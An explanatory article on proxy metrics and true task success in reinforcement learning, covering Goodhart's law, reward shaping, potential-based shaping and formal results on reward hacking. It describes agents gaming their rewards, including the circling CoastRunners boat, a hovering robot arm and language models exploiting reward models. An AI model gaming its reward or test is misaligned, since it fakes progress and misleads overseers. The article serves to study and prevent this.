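# When the Score Rises and the Task Gets Worse: Proxy Metrics and True Success in Reinforcement Learning

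## What are the proxy and the true metric, and why use a proxy at all?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. The score is usually a proxy metric, a number that designers use in place of what they want from the task because it is easier to obtain or learn from. The true metric measures what they do want, such as the share of attempts in which a robot completes its job. The two often rise together, but further training can also raise the score while making the machine worse at the task.

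In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it turned in a wide circle there, timing each pass to hit them as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

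OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a player's score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. It therefore used the same score to train the agent and to grade it. The problem was obvious to anyone watching the boat, but someone who saw only the benchmark figure would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalled Amodei's reaction: "It explains the safety problem".

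### The basic vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, now usually a neural network with internal numbers that training adjusts. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at the task from start to finish. In CoastRunners, the policy turns the current picture of the game into steering commands, and one run of the game is an episode.

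After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory course, defines the goal of the whole exercise as finding the policy with the highest expected return. Often the sum counts later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return of an episode τ is

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

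At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37 per cent of its face value.

The true metric also assigns a number to each episode. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "true task performance metric" and writes it as M(τ). It might be 1 if the agent reached its goal and 0 if it did not. Every episode therefore has two numbers, R(τ) and M(τ). Training pushes up the average of R. Unless the designer has built M into the reward, training does not use M, so M improves only to the extent that the behaviour that raises R also raises M.

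During training, the policy changes in response to reward. To evaluate the policy, somebody holds it fixed, runs it for a number of episodes and records how it did. The evaluator doesn't have to record the same quantity that drove the training, but many do because it is already available.

### Why success alone makes a poor teacher

The obvious remedy is to make the reward equal to the true metric. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto recommend roughly this in the field's standard textbook. They advise designers to use the reward to convey what they want the agent to achieve, and to let the agent work out how. Booth and colleagues note that designers seldom follow this advice because it is hard to learn from a signal that only indicates success.

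Many reinforcement learning algorithms run a batch of episodes, compare the returns, and make the actions from the better episodes more likely. This doesn't work when every episode has the same return. Suppose that an untrained robot arm, moving more or less at random, seats a peg in its hole once in 10,000 attempts, and that the reward is 1 for a seated peg and 0 otherwise. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes will contain no success, so every return in them will be 0. An attempt that missed the hole by a millimetre will have the same return as one that threw the peg across the room, and the algorithm will have no basis for favouring the near miss.

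On a real machine, each of those attempts also takes time, wears the hardware and usually requires a person to put the peg back. At one minute per attempt, 10,000 attempts take almost seven days of work around the clock, for a single expected success. Some goals take a lot of human effort to measure even when no hardware is involved. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives two examples from language models: how helpful an answer is and how accurate a factual claim is. A person has to check either one carefully, which is too slow for an algorithm that requires many thousands of such judgments.

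### The usual stand-ins

Designers get round these obstacles with four main kinds of proxy. The first is the shaped reward, in which they add terms for partial progress, such as a little reward for every centimetre by which the gripper approaches the peg. Booth and colleagues study a small example, a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. A sparse reward would be 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for the rest. Earlier researchers, working with a version of the task that has no time limit, had found that another set of values worked best:

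| State of the agent | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The difference between −0.05 and −0.01 is the shaping. It gives drinking a small reward of its own, so the agent gets a signal before it has ever eaten. The danger is that an agent collects such terms at every step, so the small amounts add up.

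A reward model replaces the hand-written formula with a trained network. People compare or rate a limited number of behaviours, the network learns to predict their verdicts, and the algorithm then optimises the prediction. This is common practice for language models. In a 2025 essay, Clark compares a chatbot trained on a reward that only correlates with being helpful to the boat, which was trained on a score that only correlates with racing. The two problems have the same structure, but the designers of CoastRunners wrote a scoring rule that anyone can read, whereas a reward model's rule is learned and stored in the network's weights.

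Engineers compute an offline score from recorded data, without running the policy in its environment. For a robot that learns by imitation, the usual score is validation loss, which measures how far the policy's predicted actions are from a human demonstrator's on recordings kept out of the training set. Computing it takes seconds, while a real trial takes minutes of somebody's time. A simulator result is a success rate or return in a software model of the machine and its surroundings, where thousands of episodes can run in parallel without damaging any hardware. Engineers use offline scores mostly to decide which policy to keep, and they use simulators both for that and for training.

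Imperfect proxies often work well, as OpenAI's CoastRunners post concedes, and in many tasks no training would happen without them. Still, designers mostly choose their proxies informally. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in the food-and-water world, and told them the true metric. Fifty-three per cent wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from the task. A test of 30 people on a toy problem can't establish the error rate of the whole profession, but these experts had a very simple problem and knew the true metric.

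### Goodhart's law

Economists met the general problem before engineers did. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set monetary targets. Each bank chose the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation, and tried to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975, many of those steady relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 might have explained why the relationships weakened somewhat. But he noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

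At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart said that any statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies the paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. Goodhart himself described the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

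The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper about the spread of auditing in British universities. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician who traced the history, notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability the year before. Strathern's version is about the measure itself, whereas Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship and includes the words "tend to". Strathern's also allows no exceptions, which makes it easier to remember but false as a general claim, because many proxies remain good measures after becoming targets.

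### Rising, stalling and falling

When someone optimises a proxy, the true metric may rise along with it, stop rising, or fall. Mathematicians have recently defined these outcomes precisely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, refined this distinction by examining how the average of the goal G, taken over cases where the proxy M exceeds a threshold m, changes as m increases.

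If the average of the true metric G climbs to its maximum, G has risen with the proxy M. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish two ways this can happen. M can stay correlated with G even among the highest scorers, or the correlation can fade to zero while the average of G still reaches its maximum. They call the second case benign, so a proxy can lose its correlation with the true metric among high scorers without necessarily causing harm. In the weak case, the average of G never passes some ceiling below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

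These definitions describe what happens in the limit, as optimisation continues without end. Real training stops, so judging its outcome requires a point of comparison, such as the policy before optimisation (the base policy) or a copy saved earlier in the run (a checkpoint). The choice matters because one run can pass through all three outcomes in turn. OpenAI reports this pattern for language models trained against a reward model on tasks such as summarisation, where the true objective improves for a while and then starts to decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains the decline by how the model's outputs change. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with good quality. Strong optimisation then drives the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features dominate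 the scores of those outputs. The survey uses the usual term, reward hacking, for behaviour that scores well by exploiting the difference between the proxy and the goal.

### Wrong from the start, or broken by use

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, reserve the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation itself causes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. A bad result from a proxy that never had such a relationship is therefore not a Goodhart effect.

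In the food-and-water world, some proxies are wrong from the start. Suppose the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as large as the reward for being fed. The best policy is then to walk to the water and keep drinking, and the agent never needs to eat. One can find this fault before any training by reading the four reward values. Booth and colleagues discarded all such reward functions from their computer experiments for this reason.

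Manheim and Garrabrant use a wind gauge as an example of a measure that fails only at the extremes. In ordinary weather, its readings are a good guide to wind damage. Above the wind speed it was designed for, the gauge may read systematically low, and the relationship between its readings and damage changes. Someone who checked the gauge against a year of normal weather would find it accurate, but if they then picked out the highest readings, they would be using it in the range they had not checked.

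In CoastRunners, a high score and a finished race probably went together among human players, because a person who races around the course hits targets along the way, though OpenAI gives no figures on this. The lagoon was always in the game, but an optimiser searching for points found a way of playing that few people would think of or bother with. A proxy is accurate only over some range of behaviour, and optimisation moves the policy outside the range where anyone measured it. A check on ordinary behaviour can therefore catch a proxy that was wrong from the start but miss one that training will break.

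### Hidden regressions, and what "true" means

A hidden regression is a drop in the true metric that does not show in the figures people are watching. ("Regression" here means getting worse, as in software engineering, not curve fitting.) Suppose a robot arm completes 80 of 100 attempts at one checkpoint and 65 of 100 at a later one, while its average return rises from 500 to 620. A team that plots only the return will record an improvement and ship the later policy. Running 100 trials of each checkpoint would reveal the drop, but trials take a lot of resources, and the team used a proxy to avoid them.

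A metric is "true" only relative to what the evaluator has decided to want. For a player who cares only about points, the boat in the lagoon succeeds. OpenAI's informal goal for CoastRunners has three parts (finish, finish fast, finish ahead of the others), so whether a boat that finishes last in a good time did well depends on how the evaluator weighs them. Human judgement does not settle the matter either, because even people's stated preferences can fail to capture what they care about, as OpenAI notes in *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Somebody has to choose the true metric, and that choice can leave things out. For example, if a factory counts an episode as a success whenever the peg ends up in the hole, its true metric can rise while the robot scratches more of the parts.

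## How can a shaped reward rise while the task is completed less often?

A shaped reward also gives the agent credit for partial progress, so the return can rise because the agent completes the task more often or because it collects more of this credit. With some shaped rewards, the agent collects more credit by completing the task less often. An invented example with round numbers shows how.

### An arm that learns to hover

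Suppose a robot arm has to put a peg in a hole, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. At each step, the arm receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how close the peg is to the hole. Fully inserting the peg gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode.

Policy A, saved early in training, seats the peg in 80 per cent of its episodes. A successful episode lasts 40 steps with an average reward of 0.5 per step, so its return is 20 + 50 = 70. A failed episode runs for all 100 steps at 0.5 per step, so its return is 50. The mean return is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66.

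Policy B comes from later in the same run. It brings the peg to just above the hole and usually keeps it there. It succeeds in 30 per cent of episodes, and these still return 70. Failed episodes now return 90, from a reward of 0.9 on each of 100 steps. The mean return is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 90 = 84.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes completed | 80% | 30% |
| Mean return | 66 | 84 |
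| Part of the return from closeness | 26 | 69 |
| Part of the return from finishing | 40 | 15 |

The total rose by 18 points because the closeness term rose by 43 while the finishing term fell by 25. Plotting the two terms separately would show the fall in the finishing term, but training plots often show only the total.

A success earns 20 points more than a failure under policy A, but 20 points less under policy B. Training therefore favours success under A. If B went back to succeeding in 80 per cent of its episodes, with nothing else changed, its mean return would drop from 84 to 74, so training would discourage the change. The reward function is the same for both policies, and so is the return for a success, but a failure earns more under B because the policy has become better at failing close to the hole. A designer who looked at early episodes would have correctly found that successes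 outscored failures, but that finding doesn't hold under B.

Finishing ends the episode, so the agent gives up the closeness reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. If the peg's position earns 0.9 per step and 60 steps are left, hovering to the end earns 54, while finishing immediately earns 50. The agent would score highest by hovering until the last moment and then seating the peg, but only if it can observe the clock and seat the peg reliably on demand. Discounting at γ = 0.99 doesn't remove the incentive to delay, because putting off the finish by one step reduces the bonus's value by 0.5 and earns another 0.9 in closeness reward.

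Raising the completion bonus fixes the ranking only if the bonus is large enough. With a bonus of 80, every success returns 100 and no failure returns more than 90. Policy B still has the higher mean, 93 against 90 for policy A, because the mean also includes what each policy earns when it fails. Policy A leads only when the bonus exceeds 86. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a much wider margin, with a completion reward always at least ten times what the agent can collect beforehand. The stated reason is that agents otherwise tend to stagnate in high-reward unfinished states. In the peg example, this rule would mean a bonus of at least 900, which is more than enough, but the designer has to know the maximum reward an unfinished episode can return.

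If an episode can end early, a penalty at each step gives the agent a reason to end it, just as a reward at each step gives it a reason to prolong it. Suppose the designer removes the closeness reward and subtracts 1 point per step to encourage speed, and that dropping the peg also ends the episode. With the original bonus of 50, a success after 40 steps returns 10 and a failure returns −100, so a policy that succeeds in 80 per cent of its episodes averages −12. An arm that throws the peg away at step 5 scores higher, at −5, without completing the task.

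### Paying for the change in closeness

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of progress reward that avoids these faults. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. In the peg example this could be the closeness of the peg to the hole. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task's own reward,

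F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1 this is simply the change in potential. The agent earns points by getting closer and loses them by moving away.

Consider an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted sum of the extra terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) when the agent enters s₁, and the second takes away the same γΦ(s₁) when it leaves. Every later state cancels in the same way, except the last. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and all that remains of it is

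γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence this term because the starting state comes before its first action. Every policy's expected return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The original theorem is about the best policy, but Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, notes that the identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

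In the peg example, suppose the arm starts at a closeness of 0.2 and γ = 1. Moving the peg to just above the hole earns 0.7, and each step of hovering there earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. When the episode ends, by success or by running out of time, the potential drops to zero and the agent loses points equal to its last closeness. The extra terms therefore sum to −0.2 in every episode. Policy A now averages 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 = 39.8 and policy B averages 14.8, so the policy that succeeds more often also scores higher. With γ = 0.99, each step of hovering loses 0.009 points.

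Extra terms with a constant sum can still be useful because of when they arrive. The arm gets its 0.7 on the way to the hole, long before it has ever seated a peg, so the algorithm can favour a good approach straight away. How much this helps depends on the learner's initial value estimates and the size of the task's own rewards, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based terms with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster, but they were far less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which made them easier to tune.

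Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change which policy is best, unless the designer assumes something more about the environment. Adding a potential preserves the ranking of policies under the task's own reward, so if that reward already favours the wrong behaviour, the mistake remains.

### Where the cancellation fails

The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change which policy is best, because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. The first is therefore worth more whenever γ is above about 0.1, which is true of every discount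 factor in common use.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, including when time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode. A designer can easily remember the rule for success and forget it for the time limit. Suppose that seating the peg earns a reward of 1, that γ = 1, and that the potential is twice the closeness. If the designer sets the potential to zero for a seated peg but not at the time limit, an arm hovering at the end keeps 1.8 points while an arm that finishes gets 1, so the hovering problem returns even though every step used the right formula.

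Some designers keep a potential at the end on purpose. In *Tev* (2026), a system for training AI agents on long tasks, a run that passes earns 1 + λ and a run that fails earns at most λ, depending on how far it got, so no failure can outscore a success. *Tev* acknowledges that this preserves the ranking of individual runs but not of policies whose results vary from run to run. With λ = 0.5, a policy that passes 40 per cent of its runs and gets nine-tenths of the way in the rest averages 0.87, more than the 0.75 averaged by a policy that passes half its runs and gets nowhere in the others.

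Leaving out the discount factor also breaks the cancellation. If the designer adds a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but the algorithm discounts later rewards, a discounted residue of (1 − γ)Φ(s) remains for each state along the way. At γ = 0.99, the agent is again rewarded for closeness, at a hundredth of the old rate. This may be too small to matter beside a bonus of 50, but it can matter when the reward for finishing is small.

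Even correct shaping can produce a misleading plot. The terms cancel in the discounted sum, which is what the algorithm optimises, whereas training plots commonly show the plain sum of rewards per episode. With a potential of zero at the end, the plain sum of the shaping terms is

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

and the part in brackets depends on what the agent did. Suppose that the potential is minus the distance to the hole in centimetres, that γ = 0.99, and that the arm starts 50 cm away. An arm that never moves collects 0.5 on each of the first 99 steps and 50 on the last, so the plot shows 99.5. An arm that reaches the hole in 40 steps, at an average distance of 25 cm, shows about 60. The discounted sum is exactly 50 in both cases. Unless finishing pays at least 40 or so, the motionless arm has the higher curve. The algorithm isn't misled, but a person who uses the curve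 to choose a checkpoint could be.

### A bicycle, a humanoid and a pile of bricks

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known failure of shaping, in which an agent was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted by Klassen, Randløv and Alstrøm explain that their first reward function rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

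Suppose the reward had been one point per metre gained toward a distant goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap and 60 metres further away on the other, so it earns 60 points per lap. Later accounts sometimes describe the bicycle as circling the goal itself, as *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does. A circle centred on the goal would have earned nothing from this reward, because the bicycle's distance from the goal would never change. *ELLA* rewards agents for completing simple sub-instructions, and it avoids this kind of loop by rewarding each one at most once per episode.

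Klassen simplifies the bicycle example to a row of states. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction gives an extra 3. A step forward and a step back therefore add up to a reward of 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. Potential-based shaping would also subtract 3 for the step back, so the two steps would total −2, the same as without shaping.

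For the humanoid, a survival bonus raised the reward. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simple controllers on a standard set of walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Four of the tasks give a fixed reward for every step on which the simulated body has not fallen over. The humanoid gets 5 points per step, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns it 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. Training did produce policies that made the simulated bodies stand still for the full 1,000 steps.

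The reward ranked moving above standing still, since the same method eventually found humanoid policies that averaged more than 11,500 points. But a humanoid that is learning to walk falls often, and a fall at step 100 loses 4,500 points of bonus. Small changes to a standing policy therefore tend to lower its score, and the policy stops improving. Mania and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the bonus during training.

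Mania and colleagues kept the bonus when they evaluated the finished policies, so that their results would be comparable with other researchers'. This exposed a problem with those earlier results. Researchers often compared algorithms by how many episodes each needed to reach a given score on the humanoid task. One group used a threshold of 2,500, which a humanoid can reach by standing still for about 500 steps. Another used 5,280, not much more than a humanoid earns by standing still for the whole episode. Mania and colleagues thought neither threshold was a meaningful test of locomotion and used 6,000.

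Removing the bonus can also make a policy worse. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, using a different training algorithm, and scored every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked clearly best. With 0, the walker learned to fall forwards, and with 5 it learned to stand still. Mania and colleagues suspected that designers had added the bonuses to help policies that choose their actions partly at random, since these keep moving anyway. Mania and colleagues' own policies chose actions without randomness, which may explain why they did better without the bonus.

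In the brick case, Popov and colleagues (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added rewards for intermediate stages. At each step, the arm received 0.125 if its fingers were at the brick, 0.25 if it held the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 if the stack was complete.

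In one early version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of grasping it. It still received the grasp reward because the formula used the wrong reference point on the brick. Presumably flipping the brick raised that point high enough to count as a lift. A potential would have only partly fixed this measurement error. The cancellation works whatever the potential measures, so flipping would have added no reward overall, but the reward would still have steered early learning towards flipping.

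In another version, the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Holding a brick for a whole 150-step episode earns at most 37.5 points, while completing a stack by step 50 earns about 100. But an arm that had not yet learned to stack lost points whenever it let go, so, like the humanoid, it was stuck at a behaviour where any small change earned less.

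Popov and colleagues mention these failures in a sentence and show them in a video, but don't say how often they occurred. In their training curves, the arm never got past grasping when it was rewarded only for reaching and grasping. Once they added a reward that grew as the held brick approached the other one, the arm learned the whole task, and their final policy stacked the bricks from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starting positions. The arm also learned without shaping, from a reward for success alone, when they started episodes at random points along successful attempts, so that some began with the stack almost finished.

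### Recent failures and repairs

Language models now write some of these reward functions, and they make the same kinds of mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping terms for agents in simple grid worlds. In LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a room without stepping in lava, agents trained on the plain reward succeeded in 64.4 per cent of episodes. With the model's first attempt at shaping, success fell to 38.2 per cent. Results varied by around 20 points either way across the ten training runs, but the gap is still large. Wang, Tang and colleagues call one of the two common faults reward flooding, in which the agent piles up shaping reward without completing the task. They warn that bonuses given on every step can favour delaying the end of an episode. Shaping was still indispensable in a harder world with a key and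 a locked door, where success was 2.3 per cent without it and 97.6 per cent after the model had revised its reward using results from short trial runs.

In robot learning, Tan, Chen and colleagues (*Robo-Dopamine*, 2025) call the hovering problem a "semantic trap". A carelessly added progress reward changes which policy is best, and the agent pursues high scores at intermediate steps over the task itself. Their system estimates progress from camera images, and they fixed the reward by using those estimates for policy-invariant shaping instead of rewarding progress directly. On a real robot, the system raised a policy's success rate from almost zero to 95 per cent in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour. That result also depends on a new progress model and a human demonstration of the task, so it doesn't show how much the shaping contributed.

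*Event2Reward* (2026) uses the same form, adding β[γp(t+1) − p(t)] to the task's own reward, where p is the estimated progress and β sets the strength. It handles the ends of episodes separately. It also requires the estimate to fall when the robot loses progress, for example by dropping an object it had picked up. Otherwise the agent could receive positive shaping rewards for actions that undo its progress, much as the bicycle did on every lap.

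In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) reward actions that were more common in past successes than in past failures, and penalise actions that were more common in failures. This reward is not a difference of potentials, so by Ng and colleagues' converse, a guarantee needs a further assumption, here that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Tsao and colleagues proved that under this assumption, any policy that maximises their reward also maximises the success rate. A real robot arm doesn't quite satisfy the assumption, since the same push can seat a peg once and jam it the next time. Tsao and colleagues still report faster learning on real robots, and their reward roughly doubled the speed of fine-tuning a large pretrained robot policy.

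## When does theory say that proxy and goal must part?

Potential-based shaping provably leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Most proxies have no such proof, so theorists have tried to work out how optimising them affects the true metric. The results depend on how the proxy differs from the goal and how strongly the proxy is optimised.

### Four kinds of divergence

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four kinds, according to what breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

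| Kind | What breaks the relationship | Example from control |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | An engineer keeps the checkpoint with the best result in 20 trials, and part of that result was luck |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | A drone's reward estimates battery drain from slow flights, and training pushes the drone to speeds where air resistance makes the estimate far too low |
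| Causal | Someone acts on the proxy, or on something that produces it, and the goal does not follow | Arms that grip well also move smoothly, but an arm rewarded for smoothness learns to move slowly with the same poor grip |
| Adversarial | Another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy | A supplier finds out which ten test positions a buyer uses and tunes the robot to those |

Extremal failures can arise either because the designer fitted too simple a formula, as with the drone, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as with the wind gauge that reads low in a storm.

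In the causal example, a good grip produces both smooth movement and success, so the two are correlated until someone rewards smoothness on its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

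An incentive can also create the adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In their model of such cases, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. The reappearing targets in CoastRunners roughly fit this description.

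### Selection on noise

The regressional kind has the simplest mathematics. Let the proxy be M = G + ξ, where G is a candidate policy's true value and ξ is the measurement error. Suppose that G and ξ, both measured from their averages, are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. For a candidate that scores M, the expected true value and expected error must add up to M. Since G and ξ are interchangeable under these assumptions, each expectation is M/2. A selected candidate's expected true value is therefore only half as far above average as its score.

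For example, suppose a team has 100 checkpoints whose true success rates average 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The team tests each one in about 100 trials, which adds random error with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best measured result will typically be near 78 per cent, but the expected true success rate of that checkpoint is only 69 per cent. That is still 9 points better than a checkpoint chosen at random, but only half the 18-point gain in measured score.

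When the variances differ, the fraction is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) instead of one half. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest form to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction matters most when some measurements are noisier than others. If one of the checkpoints had scored 75 per cent in 600 trials, with an error of about 2 points, its expected true rate would be 73 per cent, which would make it a better choice than the one that scored 78.

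Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. If G has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then the expected true value of candidates selected above a high threshold m is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

With a = b and c = 0, the fraction is again one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, so the fraction is always positive and stricter selection always helps. If the errors vary more than the true values and mostly favour bad candidates, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. Even mild selection on such a proxy does harm. With normal distributions, the expected true value cannot first rise and then fall as selection gets stricter.

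A higher proxy score can stop indicating better true performance when the proxy's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, a simulator might occasionally award an enormous score because of a glitch in its physics. Keeping the top half of the candidates would discard many poor policies, but keeping only the top few would mostly select policies that had benefited from the glitch.

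El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how strict selection can be before the proxy stops being informative about the remaining candidates. Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 over all candidates. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation among the selected candidates stays clearly positive until selection keeps fewer than about one in 50 billion. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scorers can turn negative, and they suggest keeping at least 14 per cent of candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, the minimum is 49 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

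A heavier-tailed error can sometimes do less harm, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the true value averages 1 over all candidates, and candidates with large errors tend to have small true values. If the error has a density that falls off as 1/xᵇ, starting from x = 1, the average true value of candidates scoring above a high threshold m is about 1/mᵇ⁻¹. At a threshold of 10, this average is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4, even though large errors are rarer when b = 4. The result depends on both how common large errors are and which candidates get them, and a designer rarely knows either before training.

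### Why nearly every proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe no matter how the optimiser moved among the possible policies. They call a proxy and a true reward function a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

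Their main theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that the expected reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy along with every small adjustment of its action probabilities. Under these assumptions, if a pair of rewards is unhackable, either both rank all the policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same return.

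So few pairs qualify because expected return is linear in a policy's occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each multiplied by how often it occurs. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe a policy's behaviour, the true return is x, and the proxy return is nearly the same, x + 0.01y. A change that lowers x by 0.005 and raises y by 1 lowers the true return by 0.005 and raises the proxy by 0.005. A change a millionth of that size still lowers one and raises the other, so the two rewards disagree however small the region of policies one considers. This disagreement disappears only if the two rewards point in exactly the same direction.

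Potential-based shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive constant both pass this test because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Excluding bad policies does not help much, since Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

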